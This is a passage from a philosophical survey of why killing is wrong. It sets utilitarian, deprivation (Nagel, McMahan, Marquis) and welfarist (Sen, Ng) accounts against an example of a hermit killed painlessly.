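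Knutsson goes further and finds the traditional utilitarian's position more objectionable. He argues that people often accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but hardly anyone accepts killing to make room for happier beings. This seems right, but neither example involves killing innocent people who want to live, which both theories would sometimes require. Knutsson also says he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral, and denies that positive welfare exists. Most readers probably think they have had such experiences, and they will see a large loss in Smart's case that Knutsson does not.

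His main conclusion is only comparative, so someone who finds both verdicts monstrous could reject both theories. A prior-existence utilitarian does not have to accept the replacement cases, because the newcomers do not count, but would still have to approve of killing everyone if the people who already exist had bad enough futures.

### Habits and rules

Ebert makes three charges against classical utilitarianism as an account of killing. One is that it gives the wrong verdict in some cases. His main example, from H. J. McCloskey, is a sheriff who can prevent a series of lynchings only by framing an innocent man, who will then be executed. If fewer people die that way, it seems a utilitarian must tell the sheriff to do it.

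Timothy Sprigge, J. J. C. Smart and R. M. Hare all replied that real sheriffs do not know enough to be in this position. The truth might come out and destroy trust in the law, or the lynch mob might calm down on its own. People also tend to skew such calculations in their own favour. Hare said that only "archangels", with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, could safely reason this way, and that everyone else will usually do better by following ordinary moral rules. Bentham did not expect people to calculate before every moral judgement either.

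But J. J. C. Smart admitted that framing the man would be right if the sheriff did know, and that he was "not happy" about this. He also thought we should not put much trust in our intuitions about such fantastic cases. Ebert feels as sure that the framing is wrong as utilitarians feel about their principle, and he calls the result a stalemate. He puts more weight on his other two charges, which do not require such cases.

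Hare thinks that rules only help people find the right act, whereas rule-utilitarians think that rules make acts right or wrong. For them, an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules whose general acceptance would produce the most happiness. Those rules would presumably forbid even secret killings, since people who think that nobody will find out are often mistaken. Killing the hermit would then be wrong even if it did no harm. Hermarchus reasoned similarly when he explained why lawgivers punished accidental homicide. A rule-utilitarian therefore rejects premise 3, the claim that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and an Epicurean could do the same.

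It is less clear that the best rules would forbid all killings of this kind. They might allow something like R. N. Smart's licences, with officials painlessly killing people whom nobody would miss. If death is not bad for the victim, and the welfare the victim would have had does not count in any other way, the objections to such a scheme concern only the living, who might, for example, fear being killed next. These objections may be strong enough to rule out the scheme, but they seemed to miss the point in the hermit's case.

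Tännsjö rejects rule-utilitarianism for two other reasons. It might be best if everyone took to the streets against a tyrant, but if nobody else is going to, going out alone may be disastrous, and the rule would still require you to go. He also thinks that an ideal rule is too remote from the killer and the victim to explain why the killing was wrong. In *Taking Life*, a review of the book as published in 2015, Charlotte Newey argues that he dismisses the theory too quickly and ignores its most sophisticated versions, particularly Brad Hooker's, which concerns rules that nearly everyone in each new generation would internalise. She adds that Tännsjö's own advice about which rules to teach children looks very similar.

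### Wrong reasons and wrong comparisons

Ebert's second charge is that utilitarians often condemn killings for the wrong reasons, as in Susan's case. He also imagines a Roman emperor who has lions kill a slave to entertain a crowd. Hare's answer to such cases was that the Romans could have had just as much fun at chariot races or football matches, so the emperor should have provided those. Ebert agrees that this gets the right verdict. But he objects that it still counts the crowd's sadistic pleasure as a moral reason for killing the slave, though one that other reasons outweigh, whereas he thinks it is no reason at all.

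A utilitarian could exclude sadistic pleasures, but would then have to explain why some pleasures count and others do not. Excluding them would also not help with Susan, because her pain is not sadistic and clearly ought to count for something. Ebert objects to counting it in favour of killing her against her will.

Ebert's third charge is about how wrong different killings are. For a classical utilitarian, a killing is worse the further it falls short of the best available act. So, other things being equal, it is worse to kill a cheerful person than a depressed one, a popular person than a lonely one, and a skilled surgeon than a retired man who watches television all day. It is also worse if the killer later feels terrible about it. Ebert finds nearly all of this absurd, though he allows that opinion is divided about age. Jamieson had noticed that people think it especially bad when a child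 dies with "her whole life ahead of her", but also that nobody thinks it worse when a seven-year-old dies than when a nine-year-old does.

Comparisons with other acts can be stranger still. In Ebert's example, a tourist in Yemen called John beats an old tea vendor, Sameer, to death in an argument over the price of tea. Sameer has no family or friends, and John gets away with it and feels no remorse. Suppose that Sameer would have lived another ten years, at 10 units of net pleasure a day. The loss is

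$$10 \times 365.2425 \times 10 \approx 36{,}524.$$

On New Year's Eve 1994, Rod Stewart gave a concert in Rio de Janeiro to three and a half million people. If he had cancelled it at the last minute, and each of them had lost just 2 units, the loss would have been

$$2 \times 3{,}500{,}000 = 7{,}000{,}000.$$

That is nearly two hundred times as much, so a classical utilitarian seems committed to saying that cancelling the concert would have been much more wrong than murdering Sameer.

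A utilitarian can soften this a little by following Ng, who assessed motives separately from consequences. John can then be a far worse man than a singer who lets his fans down. But Ebert's claim is about the strength of the reasons against each act, which John's bad character does not change. The example also relies on adding up a very large number of small disappointments. Someone who thinks that no number of disappointed fans could outweigh a life will object to the adding itself, and would object just as much if the 36,524 units came from a serious injury instead of a killing.

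### Tännsjö's defence and his surveys

Tännsjö accepts that utilitarians must sometimes approve of murder, and thinks this counts in their favour. He uses cases of killing to test utilitarianism against the view that intentionally killing an innocent human being is always wrong, and against the view that people own themselves. He asks which of the three best explains his considered intuitions, meaning those that survive when he learns where they come from. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy.

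In one of his cases, a former torturer tells Anna, a terminally ill human rights worker, to kill one of her four children with an injection, and threatens to have all four killed if she refuses. She does it, and the other three grow up safely. Tännsjö thinks she did the right thing, though she may not have been a good mother, since a good mother might have been unable to do it. He suspects that people who condemn her have confused what to do with what sort of person to be. He also thinks all murders should be illegal, including the right ones, because nobody would feel safe if people could get away with killing others to make the world better. He uses the alarm that Bentham described to justify the law, but does not need it to explain why a particular murder is wrong.

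He also surveyed other people's views. Statistics Sweden refused to run his survey in 1999 because it feared the effect on respondents who were suicidal or had suffered in war, so he used another firm. Later surveys covered China, Russia and the USA. He told Marshall, in *the hedonistic utilitarian*, that these used random samples of 1,000 people in each country. One question described a woman whose ex-husband stalks her. He has not threatened her life, but she can never get away from him and has come to find living pointless. The police do not help. She kills him, admits it and says she had no choice.

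| Question and answer (%) | China | Russia | USA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible that she did the right thing? Yes | 10 | 27 | 44 |
| No | 86 | 68 | 51 |
| Should she be punished? Yes | 86 | 78 | 67 |
| No | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Would the death penalty be morally acceptable if it clearly reduced murders? Yes | 71 | 58 | 64 |
| No | 25 | 35 | 33 |

The remaining respondents did not know. In Sweden in 1999, 55 per cent thought the woman could have done the right thing, and 74 per cent of them still wanted her punished.

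Tännsjö suggests that many people say murder is always wrong because they do not distinguish whether a murder can be right from whether murder should be legal. The American figures show that some people do distinguish similar questions. Since 44 and 67 add up to 111, at least 11 per cent of the Americans said both that the woman may have done the right thing and that she should be punished. In Russia the minimum is 5 per cent, and in China it is zero.

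It is harder to say whether any of these people were reasoning like utilitarians. An American might have answered yes because the woman was defending herself against a man who had no right to follow her about. The question also asked only whether it was *possible* that she acted rightly. Tännsjö describes Chinese culture as strongly deontological, meaning that people think some acts are wrong whatever their results. But the Chinese respondents were the most willing to accept the death penalty if it reduced murders. They may have cared about results in that case, or many of them may have thought murderers deserved to die anyway.

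Respondents in the same three countries also answered questions about runaway trolleys, in which killing one person would save several. Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012), in *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas*, found that the Chinese respondents were significantly less likely to favour the option that did the most good. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, found a similar difference between Chinese and British participants in a laboratory version with real monetary consequences, so the difference is probably not specific to one questionnaire.

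Tännsjö told Marshall that such surveys are not evidence for or against any moral theory. If people in different countries disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, and we might be among them, so learning of the disagreement can make us more suspicious of our own reactions. This seems a sensible way to use surveys, though Newey complains that Tännsjö does not always follow it, since he sets the Chinese results aside when he discusses trolleys. She also points out that the public answered at most two questions on each topic, while Tännsjö tested the more refined cases only against his own intuitions. None of the questions in the table describes a painless killing that affects nobody else, so we can learn little from the answers about what people would say about the hermit.

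One of the refined cases is a problem for Tännsjö's utilitarianism. A dying patient faces terrible pain that no doctor can relieve. He knows exactly what is coming and refuses euthanasia because it goes against his moral and religious beliefs. His doctor could kill him painlessly, without his noticing, and be certain of getting away with it. Hedonistic utilitarianism implies that she should kill him. Tännsjö admits that this seems wrong to him, and that switching to preference utilitarianism would not help, because the patient's other desires could outweigh his wish to live. By his own method, he must either reject utilitarianism or suppose that his intuition is mistaken. According to Newey, he ends the book by giving up the intuition.

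## Death as the loss of a good future, 1970 to 1989

A total utilitarian can object to the killing because of the years the hermit lost, without deciding whether death left him worse off. Most people would say that it did, and that this is why the stranger should not have killed him. In the 1970s and 1980s several philosophers tried to explain how death could leave someone worse off when he no longer exists. Their explanation, the deprivation account, is that death is bad for someone when the life they would otherwise have had is better than the one they got.

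Nagel's *Death* (1970) set the terms of the discussion, and it concedes much to Epicurus. Nagel does not think that being dead is unpleasant, or even an unfortunate state. If people could be frozen for three hundred years and then resume their conscious lives, we would have no reason to pity them while they were frozen. The dead also do not accumulate misfortune as time passes. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare has not had more of the evil of death than Proust, though he has been dead longer. Nagel concludes that if death is bad, it is bad only because it takes away life's goods.

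Nagel argues that a loss can be bad for a person who never minds it. He imagines an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant, with a custodian who satisfies all his remaining desires. The man is in roughly the state he was in at three months old, when nobody pitied him, yet most people would think that something terrible had happened to him. To make sense of this, Nagel says, we have to consider the man he was and the man he could be now, not only his present state. The case counts against the idea that what you don't know can't hurt you. It is less useful against Epicureans than it looks, because Nagel admits some doubt about whether the man still exists, and if he does not, an Epicurean will say that there is nobody left to be worse off.

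### Subtracting one life from the other

The deprivation account applies comparativism to death. Let $P$ be a person's total welfare up to the moment of death, and $F$ the total they would have had from then on. The value of the death for them is

$$V = P - (P + F) = -F.$$

Ehlert (2024), in *Severity and death*, describes someone who dies at 40 with 100 units of welfare behind them and who would have had another 100 by the age of 80. The value of the death is 100 − 200, or −100. Past welfare cancels out, so the death would have been just as bad for someone with 10 or 500 units behind them.

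Now suppose that the person has a painful chronic illness, and that the rest of their life would have contained 30 more units of bad than good. Then $F$ is −30, and the value of the death is 100 − 70, or +30. Death is good for this person, though their whole life would still have been worth living. The account can therefore explain why euthanasia might benefit someone, which strict Epicureans cannot do.

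Whether death is bad for someone depends on the balance of good and bad in the whole future she would have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would have prospered for 25 more years and then suffered for five, her death is bad for her, even though it spares her the suffering. If she would instead have had 25 bad years followed by five slightly good ones, dying at 25 is good for her. In that case, dying at 50 would have been bad for her, because only the good years would have been left.

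Smuts calls death merely less good because it leads to nothing intrinsically bad. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the encyclopedia's example of an anaesthetic, which is good for a surgical patient because it prevents agony, whether or not it leads to any pleasure. If preventing something bad can be good for us, it seems that preventing something good can be bad for us.

But comparativism may count too many things as harms. Most people's lives would go better if they were geniuses, but not being a genius does not seem to harm them. Or suppose you decide to give a friend your winning lottery ticket, but die of a stroke before you can hand it over. Your friend's life goes worse than it would have gone, but it is odd to say that your death harmed your friend. One suggestion is that missing a good is a misfortune only if the good was reasonably likely, and another is that it must be important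 for us to have it. Neither suggestion would show that the hermit's killer did him no harm, because the forty years he lost were likely and presumably important to him.

### When is the hermit worse off?

According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, those who hold that death harms us largely agree that the harm is deprivation, but still disagree about who suffers it and when. The question of when is the timing problem. If death makes the hermit worse off, there should apparently be a time at which he is worse off, and it is not obvious when.

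Priorists think the hermit's death is bad for him before he dies. On George Pitcher's view, a death several months away can thwart a desire you have now, and so make you worse off now. The stranger would only have to make it true that the hermit's plans for the summer were never going to succeed, which doesn't require changing the past. Feit (2015) lists Joel Feinberg as another defender of this view. A hedonist can't use it, because the hermit enjoyed his last day as much as he would have if he had survived the night.

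A painful death makes someone worse off while they are dying, but that does not apply here either. Julian Lamont suggests that deprivation, too, can happen at the moment of death, because it then becomes certain that the person will not get the goods they would have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to catching an infection. The infection may make later illness certain, but it is more natural to say that we are worse off while we are ill, rather than at the moment we catch it.

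By the same reasoning, death should make the hermit worse off later, during the forty years he would have been enjoying. Neil Feit and Ben Bradley have defended this view, called subsequentism. Its defenders have to explain how a man can have any properties at a time when he does not exist. Fischer, who also supports subsequentism, calls this the Problem of Predication. One response is eternalism, the view that past and future things are just as real as present ones. On this view, we can talk about people at distant times much as we talk about people in distant places. The encyclopedia attributes eternalism to Nagel and to Harry Silverstein, who used it against Epicurus in 1980. Nagel himself remarks that for some purposes we can treat time as "just another type of distance".

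But even if the hermit is as real as anyone else, it is unclear how well off he is in the year after his death. Subsequentists need his welfare level to be zero so that they can compare it with the level he would have had, had he lived. A person in a dreamless sleep might be at zero, but the encyclopedia suggests that a dead person has no welfare level at all, just as a bag of concrete has none.

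Nagel and Silverstein also suggest that death harms us at no definite time. Solberg and Gamlund (2016), in *The badness of death and priorities in health*, favour a similar answer and point out that many goods and evils within life are hard to date. Never getting an education can be bad for someone without being bad on any particular day. When a vaccine works, the benefit is that a disease never occurs. William Grey thinks that the harm of death occurs over a period with blurred edges, like the onset of baldness. But that period must still fall before, during or after death, so his view still depends on one of the earlier answers.

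Atemporalists deny that there has to be a time when death is bad for the person who dies. Fred Feldman points out that a comparison between two whole lives is timelessly true if it is true at all, just as it is timelessly true that 6 is less than 7. This seems to fit the deprivation account best, since the difference in value between two lives has no date. An Epicurean can insist that something is bad for us only if it makes us worse off at some time. Atemporalists deny this, and the dispute then depends on whether we should expect death to resemble other misfortunes.

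### McMahan's two replies to Epicurus

In a 1988 paper, McMahan rejects the no-subject argument, which assumes that a person can suffer a misfortune only if they exist when it occurs. He calls this assumption the Existence Requirement and distinguishes it from two claims about experience. The narrow claim is that an event is bad for someone only if they experience it as bad, which implies that death is not bad for the person who dies. The wide claim is that an event is bad for someone only if it makes some difference to their experience. Death makes a difference by ending experience, so a hedonist can accept the wide claim and still think that death is bad.

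He has two replies. The first, a fallback he calls the reconciliation strategy, is that living on can be good for us even if death is not bad for us. He supports it by comparing living on with coming into existence. It would be wrong to have a child whose life would be utterly miserable, and the best explanation seems to be that existing would be bad for the child. But if existing can be bad for someone, it should also be possible for existing to be good for someone. Otherwise having children could harm them but never benefit them, and there would always be a presumption against it. Continuing to live can be good for someone in a similar way. If you might have died five years ago and have enjoyed life since, it is easy to say who has benefited, because you are still here.

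Some Epicureans would welcome at least part of this. Stephen Rosenbaum's *How to Be Dead and Not Care* (1986) defends Epicurus while assuming that being alive is generally good. Others could hold that if dying is not bad for us, living on is not good for us either. This is consistent, but most people are very sure that living on can be good for us. McMahan would rather give up the Comparative View, the principle that if living on is good for you, dying must be worse for you. He allows an Epicurean to say that dying is "not as good" for a person as living on, provided they do not call it "worse". It is hard to see much difference between the two, and an Epicurean who sees none will have to admit that death leaves the hermit worse off.

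McMahan's second reply, which he finds more satisfactory, is to reject the Existence Requirement. The fallback treats dying like never coming into existence, but he thinks the two differ crucially because death always happens to someone who has lived, whereas never existing does not happen to anyone.

McMahan also gives a counterexample. A shark kills a man who is on holiday on a remote island. At about the same time, his life's work collapses back home, and he never learns of it. The Existence Requirement allows that the collapse was a terrible misfortune for him if it happened before he died, but implies that it was no misfortune for him if it happened afterwards. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the order matters so much. A hedonist like Epicurus will say that the collapse didn't harm the man in either case, because he never heard about it, so the example can only persuade people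 who think that unknown failures can harm us.

McMahan puts more weight on the case of death itself. Most misfortunes, such as toothache, can only happen to us while we exist, but he thinks it is a mistake to extend this rule to death, because what we object to about death is precisely that we will no longer exist. An Epicurean may object that this assumes what it is meant to prove. McMahan replies that a principle must be more compelling than a firm conviction to overturn it, and he does not think the Existence Requirement is. If we reject the requirement, we may also have to accept that people can be harmed long after they die, as when the public unjustly despises a dead writer's books. McMahan thinks that only those who tie all harm to experience, such as hedonists, can avoid this implication.

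### What would have happened otherwise

To calculate $F$, we need to know which future the person lost. Nagel observes that people regard Keats's death at 24 as tragic, but not Tolstoy's at 82. Yet he says that a person's future always seems open-ended from the inside, so death at any age may deprive them of an unlimited supply of possible goods. McMahan replies that we can imagine dreadful futures as easily as happy ones. The loss depends on how the person's life would in fact have gone, and a man of 82 would not have lived much longer.

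But "if he had not died" can mean several things. Mort dies at thirty of a haemorrhage caused by cancer. His death was a mercy if the alternative was surviving the haemorrhage and spending a few more days in agony, but a tragedy if the alternative was not having cancer and living for decades more.

McMahan compares two further cases. In the first, a bus kills Joe, who is nearly thirty, but the autopsy shows that a silent disease would have killed him within two months anyway. In the second, a soldier called Ivan shoots a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have shot the officer a few seconds later. It seems plausible that the bus deprived Joe of at most two months of life, but absurd that Ivan's bullet deprived the officer of only a few seconds.

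McMahan's proposal is to imagine away the entire chain of causes that led to the death, along with anything that would not have happened without it, and then to let events unfold under the same laws of nature. Without the chain that led to Ivan's shot there would have been no Crimean War, so Boris would not have been there either, and the officer would have lived for decades. Without the chain that led to the bus, Joe would still have had the disease. And Mort would never have had cancer. (The chain includes only causes, and not background conditions such as Ivan's birth or the oxygen he breathed. McMahan admits that he cannot say exactly how to tell them apart.)

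This is a general assessment of a death, but the narrower comparisons still matter when someone has to decide what to do. Doctors who can prevent Mort's haemorrhage but cannot cure his cancer should consider only the few days they can give him.

The autopsy will not console Joe's mother. McMahan thinks she is right to grieve as much as before, because her son has lost most of a normal life. But the bus and the disease together deprived him of it, not his death alone. Gerry, a very old man, also has no future left, for several reasons at once, but McMahan thinks we have less reason to pity him because he has had a fair share of life.

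The proposal has an awkward consequence for killing. Suppose two murderers are on their way to the hermit's hut, and the first arrives ten minutes before the second. Their plans have separate causes, so the second would have killed the hermit if the first had not. On this proposal, the first murderer therefore deprives the hermit of only ten minutes of life. McMahan can say that the hermit's overall misfortune is much greater than that. But someone who measures the wrongness of a killing by the harm of the death must either find another way to measure that harm or conclude that the first murder was not very serious.

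### Weak ties to one's own future

If death is bad in proportion to the good life it prevents, it should be worst for the very young. But many people think it is worse for someone to die at twenty than a month after birth, and McMahan tried to explain why.

McMahan assumes that a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. On this view, a fetus with no mental life cannot be the same individual as the later person, so its death deprives it of nothing. A newborn may have begun to be a person, but it will remember nothing of its first month and has no plans that its later self might carry out. McMahan thinks this weakens the reasons to care, for the newborn's own sake, about what happens to it decades later.

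He therefore counts a lost good for less the weaker the connections would have been between the person at death and the same person when the good arrived. If $w_t$ is the welfare the person would have had at a later time $t$, and $r_t$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the connections, the loss is

$$\sum_t r_t\, w_t.$$

McMahan later called what this measures a person's *time-relative interest* in continuing to live. Ehlert uses a simpler version with a single $r$ for the whole future, and considers a doctor who can save either a newborn or a fifteen-year-old. If both would otherwise live to 80, the newborn would lose 80 years by dying and the fifteen-year-old 65. Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ is 0.2 for the newborn and 0.9 for the fifteen-year-old. The discounted losses are then 16 and 58.5, so the doctor should save the fifteen-year-old, as McMahan thinks most of us would say.

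Suppose that a newborn will die at one month without treatment, and that with treatment the person will inevitably die at 35. Surely we should treat the baby. But on McMahan's view death at 35 is worse than death at one month, so we seem to be choosing the worse death for the child's sake. McMahan accepts that it can be better to suffer a worse death. Death at 35 is worse for the person at the time, because they lose more that they are connected to, but a life that ends at 35 is better as a whole than one that ends at a month.

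He also gives extra weight to goods that the victim wanted or had made sacrifices for, since death can make earlier efforts pointless. But in his 1992 paper McMahan argues that thwarted desires cannot be the whole explanation. A sleeping infant presumably has no desires about its future, and it would be absurd if dying were bad for infants only when they were awake. Some people have a child only to please their partner, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything else. If they had died the year before, they would have lost this, though they had never wanted it. This counts against Voorhoeve's premise that a loss is bad for a reasonable adult only if it thwarts a desire.

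### From the loss to the wrong

Nagel's paper is about whether death is bad, with little about killing. Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, assumes that killing adults like us is wrong and asks why. He argues that the brutalising effect on the killer cannot be the explanation, because killing brutalises people only by hardening them to something already immoral. The grief of friends cannot be the explanation either, since it is also wrong to kill hermits. Solberg and Gamlund similarly argue that if death is bad only for other people, we have much less reason to save orphans and people without friends.

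Marquis concludes that killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is seriously wrong to kill adults like us.
2. The best explanation is that killing deprives the victim of all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up their future.
3. So, other things equal, it is seriously wrong to kill anyone who has a valuable future like ours.
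4. A typical fetus has a valuable future like ours.
5. So, other things equal, abortion is typically seriously wrong.

Marquis supports the second step by arguing that it explains why murder is among the worst crimes, since few other crimes take so much from the victim. It also fits the belief of people dying of cancer or AIDS that dying is bad for them because of the future they will lose. The explanation applies to infants and would apply to intelligent aliens. It may also apply to some animals, though Marquis leaves this open. It does not imply that euthanasia is wrong for people who want to die and have only pain and despair ahead of them.

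Marquis considers two rival explanations. One is that killing is wrong because it thwarts the victim's desire to live. He objects that it is also wrong to kill suicidal teenagers and people who are tired of life. He also thinks that we want to live because life is good, rather than life being good because we want it. If the desire were what mattered, we could stop an early death from being bad by getting rid of the desire.

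The other rival account is that killing is wrong because it interrupts a life already under way. This would exclude fetuses, since they have no projects or experiences to interrupt. Marquis replies that killing a patient whose future will be intolerable may be permissible, however good the past was, and that killing a patient whose future will be good is wrong, even if the patient has been in a coma. He infers that the past makes no difference. This inference seems hasty, because even the patient in a coma had a life before it, and a fetus has never had one.

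Marquis and McMahan agree about adults but not about fetuses. Marquis says that a fetus loses at least as much as an adult does, as the undiscounted formula implies. McMahan thinks that an early fetus loses nothing, because the later life would not have been its own, and that a late fetus loses less than an adult does. Marquis reasons similarly about contraception, which he thinks deprives nobody of a future. Before conception there are millions of possible combinations of sperm and egg, and no actual one to be the victim. McMahan just thinks the victim comes into existence later than conception. Epicureans disagree with Marquis more fundamentally, since they think even an adult who dies has not suffered a loss.

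If Marquis is right, premise 1 of the hermit argument is false. It says that death is neither good nor bad for the hermit, but the killing leaves him 60 units worse off. Premise 3, that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and welfarism about wrongness could both still be true, because the objection to the killing is entirely about the hermit's welfare. Marquis does not commit himself to either. He claims only that the loss of a valuable future is enough to make a killing seriously wrong, other things equal, and he allows that killing nursing-home patients who have no such future may be wrong for other reasons.

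McMahan's harm-based account makes the stronger claim that how wrong a killing is depends on how much the victim loses. The hermit would have had 60 units over forty years, or 1.5 a year on average. If he had been much older, with only one such year left, he would have lost 1.5 units instead of 60. The account implies that killing him would then have been only a fortieth as wrong, which is much harder to believe.

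## Arguments for and against welfarism, 1979 to 2016

A welfarist can explain why killing the hermit was wrong if death deprives him of forty good years. If it deprives him of nothing, the explanation must appeal to something other than harm to him, and some forms of welfarism don't allow that. So it matters whether welfarism is true, and in which form.

*Revisiting the history of welfare economics* (Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa, 2020) traces the word "welfarism" to the economist John Hicks, who used it in 1959 for a concern with the part of welfare that money can measure. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen coined it again in the late 1970s with a different meaning. Welfarists in Sen's sense judge which of two situations is better using only information about how well off each person is. For instance, if people cared only about their incomes, and the political regime made no difference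 to those, a welfarist could not take into account whether they lived under a democracy or a dictatorship.

In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) set out to criticise utilitarianism by targeting welfarism, without disputing consequentialism. As T. M. Scanlon explains in *Sen and consequentialism*, Sen treats utilitarianism as a combination of consequentialism, welfarism about value and sum-ranking (the claim that we should add up people's welfare).

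### The same welfare by taxation or by torture

Sen argued against welfarism with a case in which two policies happen to produce the same welfare levels, but one does so through torture. One man has plenty of food and a welfare level of 10, while his hungry neighbour has a level of 4. The government could tax the first man and feed the second, or it could leave the food where it is and let the hungry man, who is a sadist, torture the well-fed one for a while.

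| | Do nothing | Tax | Allow torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fed man | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Hungry man | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 15 |

A utilitarian prefers the tax to doing nothing because total utility is higher, and an egalitarian prefers it because the gap in utility is smaller. Both reasons apply equally to the torture. In general, if $u^i(y) = u^i(z)$ for every person $i$, a welfarist of Sen's kind has to rank $y$ and $z$ equally. So if the tax is better than doing nothing, the torture is too, and most people will not accept that.

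An impure welfarist, who counts other facts about welfare besides its level, can say that sadistic pleasure is worth less than the pleasure of a meal. But the hungry man might hate what he is doing and use torture only to make his neighbour hand over some food. If the welfare levels are still 8 and 7, the impure welfarist has to say that losing two units through pain is worse than losing two units through having less to eat. That view is possible, but it looks like an objection to torture restated as a claim about welfare.

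However, one can give up welfarism because of Sen's case and still keep premise 3 of the hermit argument, that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. The torture leaves the well-fed man two units worse off, so someone who accepts that premise can still condemn it. The case does support the more general idea that it matters what people do to one another, and not only how they all fare afterwards. *Sen and consequentialism* discusses Sen's later suggestion that a consequentialist who gives up welfarism can count bad acts themselves among the bad things in the world. Killings could then count as bad regardless of their effect on anyone's welfare. That would give the stranger a reason not to kill the hermit, but it would also require him to kill the hermit if this prevented two similar killings.

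### A theory of value or of all morality

Sen meant welfarism as a theory of what makes situations better or worse. According to Bramble, so did L. W. Sumner in 1996 and Holtug, whose *outcome welfarism* says, roughly, that an outcome's value depends fundamentally on the individual welfare it contains. Keller discusses welfarism as a theory of morality in general, as do Moore and Crisp (1996) in *Welfarism in moral theory*. They define it as the claim that the well-being of individuals matters morally and is the only thing that fundamentally does. Because the claim is about what matters fundamentally, they can say that promises and rights matter too, if they matter because they contribute to someone's well-being. Even a right not to be killed would need that kind of justification. Moore and Crisp argue that the criticisms made by Sen, G. E. Moore, Donald Regan and Charles Taylor fail.

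Sen wanted to reject welfarism and keep consequentialism, but the case for consequentialism may depend partly on welfarism. Scanlon thinks consequentialism is most attractive when it starts from a specific kind of value with obvious moral force, and that utilitarianism is the best example. We can easily see why we should make people's lives go better, but less easily why we should promote "the good" if nobody says what the good is. If Scanlon is right, people who reject welfarism have less reason to be consequentialists, and so less reason to think that killing the hermit could be wrong only because it makes the world worse.

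### The case for welfarism

Many people feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings, meaning beings who can be happy or miserable. Bramble thinks welfarism explains this simply. If value depends only on well-being, then nothing would matter in a universe that had no well-being in it.

Ng turns the feeling into an argument by imagining two worlds. The first is ours, except that every sentient being has been permanently changed into one that can perceive things but cannot feel happy or unhappy, and all memory of the old world has been erased. Someone called Arthur might insist that lying would still be wrong there. The second world is much like ours, except that lying does no damage and everyone enjoys it, as we enjoy jokes. Arthur's counterpart in this world thinks that lying is good. Ng then changes the second world in the same way as the first, with any small adjustments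 needed to make the two results identical. Arthur says that lying is wrong in the resulting world, and his counterpart says that it is good. Ng concludes that neither is right, because nothing matters in a world without sentient beings.

So far this is plausible, though G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. Ng's next step is much more doubtful. He argues that if something could matter in our world without affecting anyone's feelings, it could also matter in the world without feelings, since "there is no morally relevant difference between the two". But there may well be a difference. Perhaps only beings who can fare well or badly have rights, and once they exist we can violate those rights without making them feel any worse. The hermit was sentient, so someone who thinks the stranger violated his rights can still agree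 with Ng that a world without sentient beings would contain no rights to violate.

Bramble credits a simpler argument to Sumner. Pleasure, health, peace and prosperity seem good chiefly because they make lives go better, and pain and injury seem bad chiefly because they make lives go worse, so it is natural to guess that the same is true of everything good or bad. But the guess must also hold for disputed cases, such as secret, painless killing.

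Pure welfarists, who count only how well off individuals are, also argue that any other view will sometimes imply that we should make people worse off for the sake of a value that, as Keller puts it, "is of no good to anyone". Ng describes two peoples who live light years apart and can never help each other or learn anything useful from each other. Both are happy, though one is rich and the other poor. If they found out about each other, both would be miserable, the rich because they could not help and the poor because they would know what they lacked. Ng thinks the discovery would plainly be bad, but someone who values knowledge for its own sake has to say that it would be good in one way and, if knowledge is valuable enough, good overall.

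The torture case can show how general this problem is. Suppose you think the tax is better than the torture even though the welfare levels are the same. Then suppose a small bonus is added to the torture policy, raising the two men's welfare from 8 and 7 to 8.1 and 7.1. If torture makes an outcome worse by any amount, some bonus will be too small to make up for it, and you will still prefer the tax. But both men, including the one who is tortured, would be better off under the torture policy. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have used an argument of this kind to defend welfarism in law.

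This is a real problem, but perhaps not a decisive one. If the well-fed man understood the choice and agreed to the torture, much of the objection to torturing him would disappear. If he refused, his refusal might matter even though he was mistaken about what was good for him. Tännsjö's dying patient, who refuses euthanasia, is in a similar position.

### Ng on ultimate and derivative values

Ng thinks that most critics of welfarism confuse basic values with things that are valuable only because of their effects. At any given time $t$, he says, we seem to care both about people's welfare, $w_t^1, \dots, w_t^n$, and about how far people observe moral principles, $p_t^1, \dots, p_t^m$. So our aim appears to be

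$$O_t = O(w_t^1,\dots,w_t^n;\; p_t^1,\dots,p_t^m).$$

But if we care about the principles only because observing them will make lives go better later, they should drop out once we consider all times together:

$$W = \int W_t(w_t^1,\dots,w_t^n)\,dt.$$

In a 1981 reply to Sen, Ng applied this idea to torture, arguing that the ban is a good rule because breaking it would damage people's attitudes and social harmony, and so reduce welfare in the long run. Economists' habits fit this idea fairly well. Backhouse and colleagues find that economists who were welfarists in theory repeatedly appealed to equality, freedom and rights when they gave practical advice. They take this as evidence that the economists held values other than welfare, but Ng could say that the economists were using rules of thumb.

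In Sen's case, however, there is no long-run damage left for the rule to prevent. When Ng discusses other people's examples, he insists that the welfare figures in such comparisons must already include every effect, so the 8 and the 7 already include the bad effects of torture on attitudes. Ng can explain why we recoil from the torture, but he cannot say that it is worse than the tax.

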